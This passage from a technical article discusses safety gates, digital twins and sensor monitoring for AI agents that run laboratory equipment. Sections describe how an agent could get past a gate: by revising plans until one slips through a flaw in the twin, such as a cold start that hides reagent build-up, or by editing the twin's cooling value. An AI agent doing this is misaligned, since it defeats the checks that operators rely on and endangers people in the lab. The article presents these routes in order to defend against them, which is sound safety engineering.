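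A more detailed model also requires more measured values, and one wrong value can cancel the benefit of the added detail. On RoboChem-Flex, the more detailed model of the tubing was no more accurate than the simple one. For the reactor, adding a reaction rate is likely to matter much more than adding a fluid simulation, at least if the stirrer works well.

### Learned video models

People, or agents working for them, wrote the equations or rules in all the models so far. A learned world model instead learns from recordings how scenes change. Many recent ones take a camera image and a robot's next movements and generate video of what the camera should record. A policy, the program that controls the robot, can then use the generated images to choose its next movement, and the cycle repeats. At the end, a person or another AI model judges from the video whether the task succeeded.

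With learned video models, nobody has to model each object by hand. Cloth, bags and liquids are hard to describe with equations but common in videos. Learned models could also cover situations that would be dangerous to set up. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video model to a two-armed robot. They edited hazards into pictures of the workspace and looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated videos. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it was told to close a laptop and did so with scissors lying on the keyboard. Both behaviours also occurred when the team recreated the scenes with real props.

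These models are good at ranking policies. Choromanski and colleagues compared simulated results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies and found that the model ranked the policies accurately. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, also found that their model preserved rankings, although it had trouble simulating realistic contact between objects.

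Papers on newer systems report nearly perfect agreement between simulated and real-world scores. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran 4,186 simulated trials of eight policies and obtained a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard (1 would mean the two sets of scores lay on a straight line). The simulations took 100 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about a minute and a half for each 30-second trial. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 sessions.

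These results help developers choose which policy to try on a real robot, but a gate has to judge one action in one scene. Suppose that policy A succeeds in 80% of trials and policy B in 40%. A simulator that assigned successes at random, at those rates, would rank the two policies correctly but mispredict about 32% of A's individual trials and 48% of B's. High correlations across six or eight policies are also easier to reach when the policies differ greatly in quality.

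The size of the error matters too. Choromanski and colleagues' model predicted success rates that were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. An error in either direction preserves the ranking of policies if it affects them all about equally, but it could still cause a gate to misjudge a particular action.

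### Why learned models miss failures

The most serious problem for a gate is that many learned models predict success for actions that fail. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful robot movements, for example by making the gripper release an object too early, and ran the altered versions in a conventional simulator to see which failed. In one set of tasks, a released world model scored 79% of the 484 failed sequences as successes.

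Its warnings were not useful either. The model gave a failing score to 21% of the sequences that failed and to about 31% of those that succeeded. On another set of tasks, it gave a failing score to almost every sequence, including more than 99% of those that succeeded. A gate that used these scores would have accepted most of the bad sequences in the first set and refused nearly all the good ones in the second.

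Training data is a likely reason these models predict success too often. Robot recordings mostly show people completing tasks, and developers often leave out failed attempts. A model can then learn that a hand approaching a cup usually ends up holding it, and give too little weight to how the hand moves. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that this optimism was widespread across 12 model configurations. Realistic pictures were a poor guide to whether a model followed the robot's actions, and larger models weren't reliably better. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, from 324,000 short pieces of simulated robot work, that following the robot's actions consistently over a long run mattered more than visual realism.

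Learned models also underestimate how much a small change in the scene can matter. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a conventional simulator to find 60 pairs of similar scenes in which the same policy had very different success rates. It then tested seven world models on each pair. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model predicted too small a difference. In one pair, turning a bottle another 20 degrees reduced the policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

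Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with large differences, which leaves more room to underestimate than to overestimate. The 95% figure therefore doesn't apply to scene changes in general. But these sharp changes are the most important ones for a gate to predict. Random variation doesn't explain the errors, because the differences were almost the same when the team repeated the runs in the conventional simulator.

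Training on failures helps models predict them. Xu and colleagues retrained their model on altered movements known to have failed or succeeded. In the first set of tasks, the share of failures that it scored as successes fell to 30%, or 38% on average over four repeats of the training. This improvement was partly offset by more false alarms, as the share of successes scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. In tests with a real arm moving a cup, a model trained only on successes produced success-like images for 27 of 30 failed movements, while two models retrained with failures did so for 10 and 12. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its baseline model generated completed grasps when the real grasps failed. Extra training on alternative actions cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator.

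The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may be inaccurate for a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. An agent that plans with the simulator and keeps revising its plan until the gate accepts it might exploit such a flaw unintentionally.

For now, learned video models look more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than for approving actions. They can suggest scenes worth testing on real hardware, as in the laptop example. But most of these tests involve robots handling everyday objects, and a video of a clear liquid doesn't show its temperature or what is dissolved in it. *CoEnv* uses a conventional physics engine partly because the engine gives exact positions and contacts, which the agent can use to find out why a plan failed. With a generated video, the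 agent has to infer those positions and contacts from the images.

### From one prediction to a range of outcomes

A single predicted peak of 53.9°C doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is. The cooling may be weaker than modelled, perhaps because deposits have built up in the jacket, and the reagent may release more heat than expected. Several methods can turn these uncertainties into a range of predicted outcomes.

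The simplest method is a *worst-case bound*. The laboratory chooses a range for each uncertain value and calculates the most dangerous result within those ranges. Suppose the reactor's cooling could be up to 20% weaker and the heat up to 10% greater. With both at their worst, the 10-minute plan peaks at 62.7°C, above the limit, and the 30-minute plan peaks at 38.1°C. How far below the limit the peak must stay is a separate decision for the gate.

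This calculation is easy because, in the simple model, more heat and weaker cooling always raise the peak, so the worst case is at the ends of the two ranges. But if reagent can accumulate, stronger cooling may be more dangerous than weaker cooling. The worst combination may then be inside the ranges, and testing only the ends could miss it. A worst-case bound also doesn't cover values outside the chosen ranges, such as when a jacket has lost half its cooling.

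*Monte Carlo sampling* estimates how likely each outcome is. The software draws random values for the uncertain parameters, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the reactor's cooling is equally likely to be anywhere within 20% of its expected value, and the heat anywhere within 10%. If the two errors are independent, about 4% of the runs of the 10-minute plan go above 60°C.

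That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If weak cooling and extra heat always occurred together, it would be about 14%, even with the same ranges. Estimating the probability of rare events also requires many runs. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 10,000 usually won't appear in a sample of 1,000. Quevedo and colleagues also use Monte Carlo runs in their learned simulator to estimate how often a policy succeeds. Repeating the runs reduces random error, but it can't correct an error that the simulator makes every time.

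*Conformal prediction* relies on the twin's past errors and doesn't require a probability for each parameter. The laboratory takes n past runs that it didn't use to build or calibrate the model. It subtracts the predicted peak from the measured peak for each run, and sorts these errors from lowest to highest. For a bound that should hold with probability 1 − a, it takes the error at position (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up, and adds it to the new prediction. With 19 past runs and a target of 95%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the laboratory adds the largest of the 19 errors. With fewer than 19 runs, the method can't give a 95% bound.

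Bai and colleagues' twelve timed journeys through tubing show how much data an error bound requires. If the journeys had been independent, the next journey's error would have had a 12/13 chance, or about 92%, of staying within the largest error they observed, 1.4 seconds. The journeys weren't independent, so even 92% would be too high.

The guarantee holds even if the model's equations are wrong, which makes the method attractive for a twin. But it requires the new run to be comparable with the old ones, as if all had come from the same source in random order. An agent looking for better recipes breaks this condition whenever it moves to a new solvent or a higher concentration. The guarantee is also an average over runs, so a bound that holds 95% of the time overall may fail much more often for the most reactive mixtures. And if the agent tries many plans and submits the one with the lowest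 predicted peak, it will tend to choose plans for which the prediction is too low.

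## Deciding whether the action may run

The gate lets an action through only if the predicted course, widened by its uncertainty, stays within every operating limit until the system has settled. For an upper limit on temperature, the rule is:

predicted temperature + margin ≤ limit, at every moment of the run

In the invented reactor, the 10-minute plan has a predicted peak of 53.9°C, under the 60°C limit. But if cooling is 20% weaker and heat 10% greater than expected, the peak is 62.7°C, so the gate rejects the plan. The margin needed to cover these errors depends on the plan. It is 8.8°C here but only 4.8°C for the 30-minute plan, which passes with a worst-case peak of 38.1°C. With the same errors, an 11-minute plan peaks at 60.4°C and fails, while a 12-minute plan peaks at 58.3°C and passes. All these figures assume that the reagent reacts as soon as it arrives.

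A laboratory could instead set a maximum probability of crossing the limit. If the two errors were independent, the 10-minute plan had about a 4% chance of crossing it, so the plan would pass if the maximum were 5% and fail if it were 1%. The twin can't be used to choose the maximum, because the right choice depends on what happens above 60°C. A maximum of 5% may be fine if the worst result is a spoiled batch, but even 1% is probably too high if the mixture could start to decompose.

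The plan must also satisfy every other limit. *Safe-SDL* gives examples for a chemistry laboratory: pressure below 80% of the vessel's rated bursting pressure, solvent vapour below the legal exposure limit, and no contact between incompatible materials. The last is a yes-or-no condition, so a numerical margin doesn't help. The uncertainty there is whether the bottle contains what the twin has on record.

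### When the twin has no valid model

A model will return a number for almost any input. If the agent switches to a solvent with half the heat capacity and nobody updates the twin, the twin will still predict a peak of 53.9°C for the 10-minute plan. The gate therefore has to check first whether anyone has validated the model for these materials, this equipment and this range of conditions. If nobody has, the gate can refuse the action, run a more detailed model or ask a person.

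Refusing an action is the sensible default when the gate can't check it. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for a physics laboratory at Duke University, where an agent writes the code that controls lasers and voltages around trapped ions. The gate runs each script in a simulator and compares every hardware operation with limits that an operator has set for that device. If a script uses a device that has no set limits, or the simulation is inconclusive, the gate blocks the script and refers it to a person, who can add limits for the device or approve that one request.

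A model can also be valid for only part of an action. Some scripts measure an ion partway through and use the result to choose the next step. The simulator at Duke always returns a photon count of zero, so it checks only one branch. Checking every branch becomes impractical as measurements are added, because twenty yes-or-no measurements give about a million possible paths. The gate rejects scripts in which it detects such a choice, but it can miss one in unusual code. A chemistry agent would create the same problem with an instruction to add more acid if the mixture looks cloudy.

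A more detailed model may need values that nobody has measured for a new reaction. *Safe-SDL* suggests assuming a high heat release and restricting the conditions until there are measurements. The gate might allow a trial in the reactor with a hundredth of the reagent, which should release 1.2 kilojoules and warm the contents by at most 0.75°C. Ten times that much heat would warm them by only 7.5°C, and the trial would provide data for the model.

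Human review is most useful when the reviewer can find out something the twin can't, such as what is in an unlabelled bottle. A reviewer who has only the agent's plan to go on adds little protection.

### The steps of a transaction

The rule assumes that the prediction starts from the right state and that nothing else interferes with the equipment. *Safe-SDL* tries to ensure both with a transaction, an idea from databases in which a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all.

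| Phase | What the software does | Fault it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Create the request | Records the proposed change and the agent's reasons | An action that nobody can trace afterwards |
| Read and lock | Reads the sensors and reserves the equipment | Conflicting commands from two programs, or a prediction based on old readings |
| Undergo simulation | Runs the whole action in the twin | A plan that ends safely but crosses a limit on the way |
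| Test | Compares the predicted course and its uncertainty with the limits | A dangerous plan going ahead because the simulation ran without errors |
| Do | Sends the commands and stops if the sensors depart far from the prediction | A bad prediction guiding the run to its end |
| Confirm | Checks the final state and releases the equipment | A failed step entering the twin as a success |
| Abort and log | Ends the transaction and records what happened | Automatic repetition of a failed action |

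While the twin is simulating the 12-minute plan, another program might divert half of the reactor's cooling water to a different vessel. Without a lock, the gate could then approve the plan based on cooling the reactor no longer has. The lock has to cover the cooling supply as well as the reactor, so someone has to list what each action depends on.

The comparison with databases is weakest when an action fails partway, because a database can restore its earlier contents but a pump can't take back reagent that has already reacted. *UniLabOS* (2025), an operating system for automated laboratories, rolls back its record of a transfer if the final check fails. But if the pump delivered only 30 of the intended 50 millilitres, the restored record is also wrong, and the laboratory needs a new measurement before it can plan the next step.

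*Safe-SDL* also requires an acknowledgement and a root-cause analysis before an aborted transaction can return to idle. This makes sense after a physical failure. But a plan that failed only in the twin may have failed for a reason as simple as too high a feed rate, and fully investigating every such refusal would make the agent very slow.

### The catalyst example

The main example in *Safe-SDL* resembles the reactor problem. An agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once to finish a reaction quickly. The twin predicts a temperature spike to 300°C, which is more than the cooling can handle, so the gate blocks the plan and returns a suggestion to add the catalyst more slowly. The agent then proposes adding it drop by drop over 30 minutes. This plan passes, and the temperature stays within its limits during the run.

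*Safe-SDL* calls this a "documented intervention" and presents it alongside a discussion of the UniLabOS platform. But the timeline omits the reaction's name, the quantities, the date and any measured temperatures. The incident also isn't among the four case studies in *UniLabOS*, which cover liquid handling, a two-step organic synthesis, battery electrolytes and water electrolysis. In the electrolysis study, the software reduced the current to protect a catalyst when a sensor detected impure water. That was a response to a measurement, and it involved no refused plan or runaway reaction. *Safe-SDL* leaves "empirical deployment results" to future versions.

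The example is therefore best read as an illustration of how a gate should work, not as evidence that one has prevented a runaway reaction. Adding the catalyst slowly also needs more explanation than the timeline gives. Slow addition works well for a reagent that the reaction uses up on arrival, but a catalyst isn't used up in the same way. If the other ingredients are already in the vessel, the first drops of catalyst may keep driving the reaction after the pump stops. A twin would need to model the catalyst's activity and the remaining ingredients before a gate could rely on the 30-minute plan.

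### Changes after the check

A correct approval can become out of date before the action runs if someone alters the file or the state of the laboratory changes. In computer security, this problem is called "time of check to time of use".

A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed since it was reviewed, because in practice any edit produces a different code. When Bai and colleagues used a liquid-handling robot to make quantum dots, the agent tested a protocol of 236 commands in a simulator and recorded the hash of the reviewed file. The software that passed commands to the robot rejected any version with a different hash. In Delley and colleagues' supervised runs, the operator's approval likewise applied only to the script that had passed verification.

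A hash can't detect a change in the laboratory. If the reactor's contents and cooling jacket warm from 20°C to 25°C after the gate approves the 12-minute plan, the worst-case peak rises from 58.3°C to 63.3°C, even though the file hasn't changed. The agent therefore checked that the equipment was ready and idle before the quantum-dot run, recorded the device's state before each request, and checked afterwards that nothing was still moving. VERID's second simulation, at dispatch, can catch more problems than a readiness check, but only if the live twin has been updated with the change.

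The operating limits can change too. In Wang and colleagues' system, each approval covers one exact request, and an automatic approval works only once. To save time, the gate also stores the hash of each script that passes, so that an identical script can skip the simulation. If the operator later tightens a limit, the old approval remains valid until the operator removes it by hand. Wang and colleagues chose this because repeating every simulation after each change would be too slow during routine tuning. A simple alternative would be to store with each approval a version number for the limits and the twin, and to repeat the check only when the agent resubmits a script under a newer version.

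Slow agents make the problem worse. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used language models to control two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Decisions averaged 34 seconds with the real heaters and 12 seconds in a twin that paused while the model worked. The real heaters kept running on the previous command, so the readings no longer matched the expected ones, and the model needed more revisions. Newer models may be faster, but the process will still change while they work. At the feed rate of the 10-minute plan, the invented reactor would warm by about 4°C in the first 34 seconds.

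### Revising a plan until it passes

When the gate refuses a plan, the agent can revise it and try again. This is useful, but it also gives the agent repeated chances to find a mistake in the twin.

Suppose the gate wrongly passes 2% of bad plans. If an agent submits ten bad plans and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18, or 18%

If a gate wrongly passes 2% of bad plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one bad plan in fifty attempts is 64%. To keep that chance at 2% over ten attempts, the gate could wrongly pass only about 0.2% of bad plans.

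Successive revisions usually aren't independent, so the real risk could be lower or higher. If the agent changes only details that the twin doesn't model, the tenth check will give the same result as the first. But if the refusals guide the agent towards something the twin doesn't model, it may find a bad plan that passes in far fewer attempts.

The reactor has a flaw of this kind. Suppose the twin has only the simple heat balance and rejects the 10-minute plan because the predicted worst case is 62.7°C. The agent then tries starting with the contents and the jacket at 5°C instead of 20°C. The predicted worst case falls by 15°C, to 47.7°C, and the plan passes. But a reaction that doubles in speed every 10°C would start at about a third of its 20°C speed, so reagent could build up, as Westerterp described in overcooled reactors. The agent could reach this plan just by trying changes that lower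 the predicted peak.

Refusals that explain what is wrong are still useful. In another experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz asked language models to find a route from a faulty state to normal operation through a network of permitted steps. A checker identified any invalid step, and the model could revise its route up to five times. OpenAI's GPT-4o found a valid route on its first try in 80% to 100% of cases, depending on the network, and in all cases after revisions. A much smaller Llama model improved only from 25% to 30% on the largest networks, and it often failed because it repeated routes it had already tried. These models are old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents.

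The checker in that experiment was exact because a step was either in the network or not, so more attempts could only help. A gate is nearly as exact when it blocks a robot from lowering eight pipette tips into a trough that is too short for them, as long as the twin has the right dimensions. It is much less exact when it predicts the result of a new reaction. The number of attempts a gate should allow therefore depends on how wrong its model can be.

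Several remedies are possible:

- *Log every refusal.* A person reviewing the successful plan should also see the nine that failed and what changed between them. A colder start that removes 15°C from the predicted peak would stand out in such a list.
- *Limit the number of attempts.* In Vyas and Mercangöz's general design, a cautious fallback program or a human operator takes over when the attempts run out. Their heater experiment was less strict and applied the best action found so far. That was acceptable for heaters with a limit of 0.3 watts each, but a safety gate that did this would treat the failure to find a safe plan as permission.
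- *Widen the margin after repeated attempts.* This helps when a plan passes narrowly because of a small error in a parameter. It wouldn't stop the cold start, which passes with more than 12°C to spare.
- *Use a second model for the final plan.* If two models each passed 2% of bad plans and their errors were independent, both would pass only 0.04%. In practice, two models that share a missing equation or a wrong measurement will often fail together.

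The second model is probably the most valuable of these if it includes effects that the first leaves out. For the reactor, it should track unreacted reagent. It should run only once, on the agent's final plan. If the agent receives the second model's detailed results after every attempt, it can revise the plan until both models pass it, which removes much of the benefit. A failure at this stage should therefore go to a person.

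### Who can change the twin

An agent could also get a refused plan through by changing the twin. For example, raising the cooling figure in the reactor's twin from 5 to 6 watts per degree would lower the worst-case temperature for the 10-minute plan from 62.7°C to 58.3°C. An agent might do this in good faith after a single run in which the reactor stayed cooler than predicted. But a cool room or a weak batch of reagent could have caused the lower temperature.

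In Bai and colleagues' system, one agent constructs the twin, another plans the experiments, and a third uses the twin to look for hazards and write the rules that commands must satisfy. This division of work can catch some careless mistakes. But all three agents depend on the same twin, so a shelf missing from it will also be missing from the plan and the safety rules. Agents running on the same language model may also make similar assumptions.

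Not letting agents build any of the twin would slow the work, since they can build in hours what might take engineers much longer. People also leave things out of models. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) found that language models could automate much of the work of producing digital models for industry, but it lists the need for precise models, and for people in safety-critical situations, as limits of the approach.

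A reasonable compromise is to let agents draft the twin and propose corrections, but bar the planning agent from editing the copy that the gate uses. A correction should take effect only after it has improved predictions on runs that the agent didn't select, and it should cancel earlier approvals that relied on the old version. The operating limits need stricter protection, because measurements can reveal a wrong cooling figure but not how much risk a laboratory should accept. In Wang and colleagues' system, only the operator writes these limits.

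### Control barrier functions

The gate judges a plan before it starts. A control barrier function can adjust the commands many times a second while the plan is running. It measures how far the system is from a limit and restricts how quickly that distance can shrink. For temperature, *Safe-SDL* gives the condition:

dT/dt ≤ γ(T_max − T)

Under this condition, the contents may warm quickly when they are far below the limit, more slowly as they approach it, and not at all once they reach it. The constant γ sets how early the restriction begins. If the agent's command satisfies the condition, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the software sends the closest command that does.

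Suppose the 5-minute plan got past the reactor's gate, and γ is 0.5 per minute. At 50°C, the software lets the contents warm by at most 5°C a minute, but the plan would warm them by 9.4°C a minute, so the software cuts the feed to about 71% of the planned rate. At 60°C it allows only half the planned rate, at which the reaction releases heat as fast as the jacket removes it. The batch takes longer, and the agent needs a record of the change, or it will later attribute the result to the planned feed rate.

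This works only if the software can still control the temperature. If the contents reach 60°C while the vessel still holds a lot of unreacted reagent, there may be no command that satisfies the condition. The software also needs a working thermometer and a roughly correct heat balance. *Safe-SDL* runs this software on dedicated hardware, separate from the planning software. This protects it from a crash elsewhere, but not from an error its equations share with the twin's.

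### Interlocks and built-in limits

The reactor's interlock could be a thermostat that cuts power to the reagent pump when the contents get too hot, but leaves the stirrer and cooling on. It would have its own sensor, so it would work even if the main thermometer had drifted. For robots, Bai and colleagues enforce speed limits and stop the arm when its force sensors detect unexpected contact. People can also stop the whole workflow through a separate control. These protections don't depend on the language model refusing dangerous instructions. That matters because GPT-6 Astra and other models carried out unsafe instructions in tests on real robots that Bai and colleagues cite.

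*UniLabOS* runs its interlocks on computers in the laboratory, so they keep working when the internet connection fails. They still depend on those computers, unlike a thermostat wired directly to the pump.

Some hazards are better kept outside the agent's control. In Wang and colleagues' laboratory, the simulator can't check the oven that supplies atoms to the ion trap. The oven has its own power supply with no connection to the agent, so the agent can't turn it on.

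A laboratory can also limit how much damage an approved action could do. For example, a smaller syringe limits how much reagent can enter the reactor, whereas a thermostat that stops the pump can't remove reagent that has already built up. If the syringe held only 45% of the reagent, reactor contents starting at 20°C would reach at most about 57°C, even if all of that reagent reacted at once and gave off 10% more heat than expected while the cooling failed completely. This protection would end when someone refilled the syringe, so the laboratory would first need to check that the first portion had reacted.

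## Comparing the prediction with sensor data

The gate approved the hypothetical reactor's 12-minute plan because the twin predicted that the contents would stay below 60°C, even with 20% weaker cooling and 10% more heat than expected. Once the pump starts, the software can compare that prediction with the thermometer readings. The two will never match exactly, so the software has to distinguish ordinary noise from prediction errors that matter. A large error should stop the run within seconds, but an error of half a degree may take many readings to detect.

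### What to store before the run

The software should save the prediction before the first command reaches the hardware. The twin updates from sensor data during the run, so a prediction calculated afterward would already include part of the result and would look more accurate than the one the gate used.

The record needs the whole predicted course, because a run can go wrong in the middle and still end at the right temperature. It also needs the prediction's uncertainty, since an error of 1°C means little if the twin was only accurate to 3°C. Recording the starting state helps to explain an error later. If the contents started at 25°C but the twin's starting value was 20°C, rerunning the same model from 25°C should remove most of the difference. Each record also needs the twin's version, because if someone changes the twin's cooling figure on Tuesday, Monday's errors came from a different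 model.

The hardware may also receive commands that differ from the planned ones, for example when a control barrier function cuts the feed. The software then has to rerun the stored version of the twin with the actual feed before comparing the prediction with the sensor data.

VERID, the twin that Delley and colleagues built, saves a full snapshot of its state before, during and after each block of commands. *Safe-SDL* signs its logs cryptographically so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.

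### Matching the times

An error in timing can look like an error in temperature. At the start of the 12-minute plan, the contents warm by about 6°C a minute. If the pump starts 10 seconds later than the twin assumed, the readings will be about 1°C below the prediction even though the model is right. A thermometer in a protective sleeve has about the same effect if it takes 10 seconds to respond.

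It helps to put every device on one clock, as VERID does, and to count time from the moment the pump actually started. The software can then calculate the prediction for the exact time of each reading, allowing for the thermometer's delay. Counting the volume pumped instead of the minutes, as Bai and colleagues' tubing model does, also keeps the prediction and the readings aligned during a pause.

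Software can also stretch or squeeze one record until it fits the other. This is useful for comparing the shapes of two curves but risky here, because it would hide a delayed reaction.

### Stopping a run that leaves its predicted range

*Safe-SDL* calls for an automatic abort when a run "deviates significantly" from its predicted course. A sensible boundary is the range of errors that the gate allowed for when it approved the plan. Six minutes into the 12-minute plan, the predicted temperature is 42.5°C. With 20% weaker cooling and 10% more heat, it would be 47.2°C. A reading of 49°C is too high to be explained by those errors, even with some allowance for thermometer noise. The gate approved the plan on the assumption that the errors would be smaller, so the software should stop the feed now, even though the temperature is still 11°C below the 60°C operating limit.

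A reading can also be too low. With 20% stronger cooling and 10% less heat, the contents would be at 38.5°C after six minutes. A lower reading, such as 36°C, could mean that the reagent is building up unreacted.

One reading a minute is too slow for this check, since the temperature can change by several degrees in that time. With a reading every second, electrical interference could cause needless aborts, so the software might require two or three readings in a row outside the range before aborting, which delays the abort by only a couple of seconds.

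### Errors too small to stop a run

Many errors don't push a sensor reading out of range. In *Detection of Abrupt Changes*, Basseville and Nikiforov (1993) point out that the main problem in most applications is detecting small changes. In aircraft navigation, for example, small sensor faults add up to a serious error in the plane's estimated position.

The same can happen with a pipette that takes 51 microlitres whenever the software commands 50. If each draw also varies randomly by about 0.5 microlitres, the lasting error on a single draw is only twice the random variation. After 20 draws, the lasting error adds up to 20 microlitres, while the random errors partly cancel and come to about 2.2 microlitres (0.5 × √20). A microlitre of water weighs about a milligram, so a balance under the trough that is accurate to a few milligrams would reveal the 20-microlitre error, though the twin would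 have to allow for evaporation.

Other results are available only at the end of a step. Delley and colleagues first tried a dye dilution in which each step should have reduced the concentration by a factor of 2.00. The plate reader measured factors of only about 1.4 to 1.5 for three of the dyes and 1.6 to 1.8 for the fourth. After the agent changed the pipetting height and the mixing, the average factors were between 1.92 and 1.99.

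Software that compares channels only with one another can mistake a correct channel for a faulty one when most of the others are wrong. In a later experiment, seven of the robot's eight tips carried extra dye into the wells, so the eighth channel read 28% to 47% below the others and appeared to be faulty.

Some records, such as whether a plate is in the reader, have no random variation to allow for, so one confirmed mismatch is enough to stop the next step.

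### Measuring a residual against its expected spread

A residual of 0.5°C could be trivial or alarming, depending on how much the residuals normally vary. The software therefore divides each one by its expected spread, or standard deviation:

z = (measured value − predicted value) / expected spread

A Kalman filter, which combines predictions with noisy readings, gives the expected spread of the residual. In the reactor example, the prediction for the next minute had a variance of 0.09 and the thermometer a variance of 0.16. The residual's variance is their sum, 0.25, so its expected spread is the square root of that, 0.5°C. The reading of 41.0°C was 0.5°C above the prediction of 40.5°C, so z = 1. Even when nothing is wrong, about 32% of readings are at least that far from the prediction.

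The whole-run prediction that the gate used is wrong in the same direction minute after minute if the cooling is slightly weaker than modelled. The filter predicts only one minute ahead, starting each time from a corrected estimate. If its model is right, its residuals are nearly independent of one another, which makes them much easier to test.

However, the filter can hide part of an error. If the thermometer starts reading 0.5°C too high, the filter moves its estimate towards the false readings. With the weight of 0.36 from the earlier example, the average residual soon falls to about 0.18°C. A heat source missing from the model is easier to detect, because it keeps pushing the temperature above the filter's prediction. About 7 watts of extra heat would keep the average residual at 0.5°C. A laboratory should therefore test both sets of residuals, with a separate expected spread for each.

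### Testing several sensors at once

Two sensors can each look normal while the combination is very unlikely. The chi-squared test combines all the residuals from one moment into a single number:

χ² = rᵀ S⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of residuals. S is their covariance matrix, which contains the variance of each residual and the extent to which each pair tends to vary together. A Kalman filter with several sensors calculates S as part of its normal work. For two sensors with normalised residuals z₁ and z₂ and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

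χ² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

If the reactor had a second thermometer with the same noise as the first, an error in the predicted temperature would affect both residuals equally, so they would tend to be high or low together. With the variances above, their correlation ρ would be 0.09 / 0.25, or 0.36.

If both thermometers read 1.0°C above the prediction, z is 2 for each and χ² is 5.9. With two sensors and normally distributed errors, the chance of a value at least that large is e^(−χ²/2), or about 5%. If one reads 1.0°C high and the other 1.0°C low, χ² is 12.5 and the chance is 0.2%. The second case is less likely, even though the residuals are the same size, because an error in the prediction would shift both residuals in the same direction.

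The test gets worse at detecting a deviation in a single sensor as more sensors are added. With 20 sensors and nothing wrong, χ² averages 20 and exceeds 45.3 about once in a thousand readings. If one sensor is off by four times its expected spread, the average rises to 36, still below 45.3. Yet a single sensor would show a residual that large by chance only about once in 16,000 readings. A laboratory with many sensors should therefore also check each one separately.

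### From Wald's sequential test to CUSUM

The chi-squared test checks each moment separately, so it can't find an offset that is small in every reading. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a test that adds up evidence from successive readings until there is enough to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the normalised residuals average zero or that they average δ.

After each reading, the software adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the second hypothesis explains the reading than the first. For independent, normally distributed residuals, this is:

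log-likelihood ratio = δ(z − δ/2)

For an offset of one spread, δ = 1 and each reading adds z − 0.5 to the total. The test ends in favour of an offset when the total reaches about ln((1 − β)/α), and in favour of no offset when it falls to about ln(β/(1 − α)), where α is the accepted probability of a false alarm and β that of a miss. If both are 1%, the limits are 4.6 and −4.6. A real offset raises the total by 0.5 per reading on average, so the test takes about 10 readings. A test with a fixed number of readings would need 22 for the same error rates.

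Wald's test works well for a question with a clear starting point, such as whether a newly fitted thermometer reads too high. It is less suitable for continuous monitoring, because a fault can begin at any time, including just after the test has ended with a result of no offset. Removing the lower limit would keep the test running, but after 100 good readings the total would be −50 on average, and a real offset would then take about 100 readings just to bring it back to zero.

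The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, fixes the problem by never letting the total fall below zero:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

The alarm goes off when the sum S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is subtracted from each normalised residual z so that noise doesn't build up. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects readings that are too low.

Basseville and Nikiforov describe CUSUM as a repeated version of Wald's test. In TU Berlin's *CUSUM and Change Detection*, each new low in Wald's running total acts as a restart. CUSUM's allowance is half the offset because Wald's formula subtracts that amount. Bourazas (2026) notes in *Statistical Process Control* that this allowance gives the shortest average delay for a given rate of false alarms. This holds when the offset is exactly the chosen size, which a laboratory rarely knows in advance.

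CUSUM keeps testing until it raises an alarm, so it will eventually raise a false one, however high the threshold. Its performance is therefore measured by the average number of readings between false alarms and the average number needed to detect a real offset.

The same method works when each outcome is either a success or a failure. Suppose a robot normally fails to grip 2% of vials, and the laboratory wants to know if the rate has risen to 10%. Each failure adds ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.61, to the sum, and each success subtracts ln(0.98/0.90), or 0.085. With a threshold of 4, three failures in 12 attempts would set off the alarm.

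### A steady half-degree offset in the reactor

Suppose the reactor starts to run a steady 0.5°C above the minute-ahead prediction. The expected spread is also 0.5°C, so the offset is one spread and the right allowance is 0.5. The laboratory sets the threshold at 5. Ten invented readings might look like this:

| Minute | Residual (°C) | z | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
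| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 5.6 |

The largest residual is 1.1°C, so none of these readings would exceed a common limit for single readings, three times the spread, or 1.5°C. But the sum passes 5 at the tenth reading, about the average delay for this offset.

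The next table compares CUSUM with the three-spread limit. Each figure is an average number of readings on one channel, with alarms for both high and low readings.

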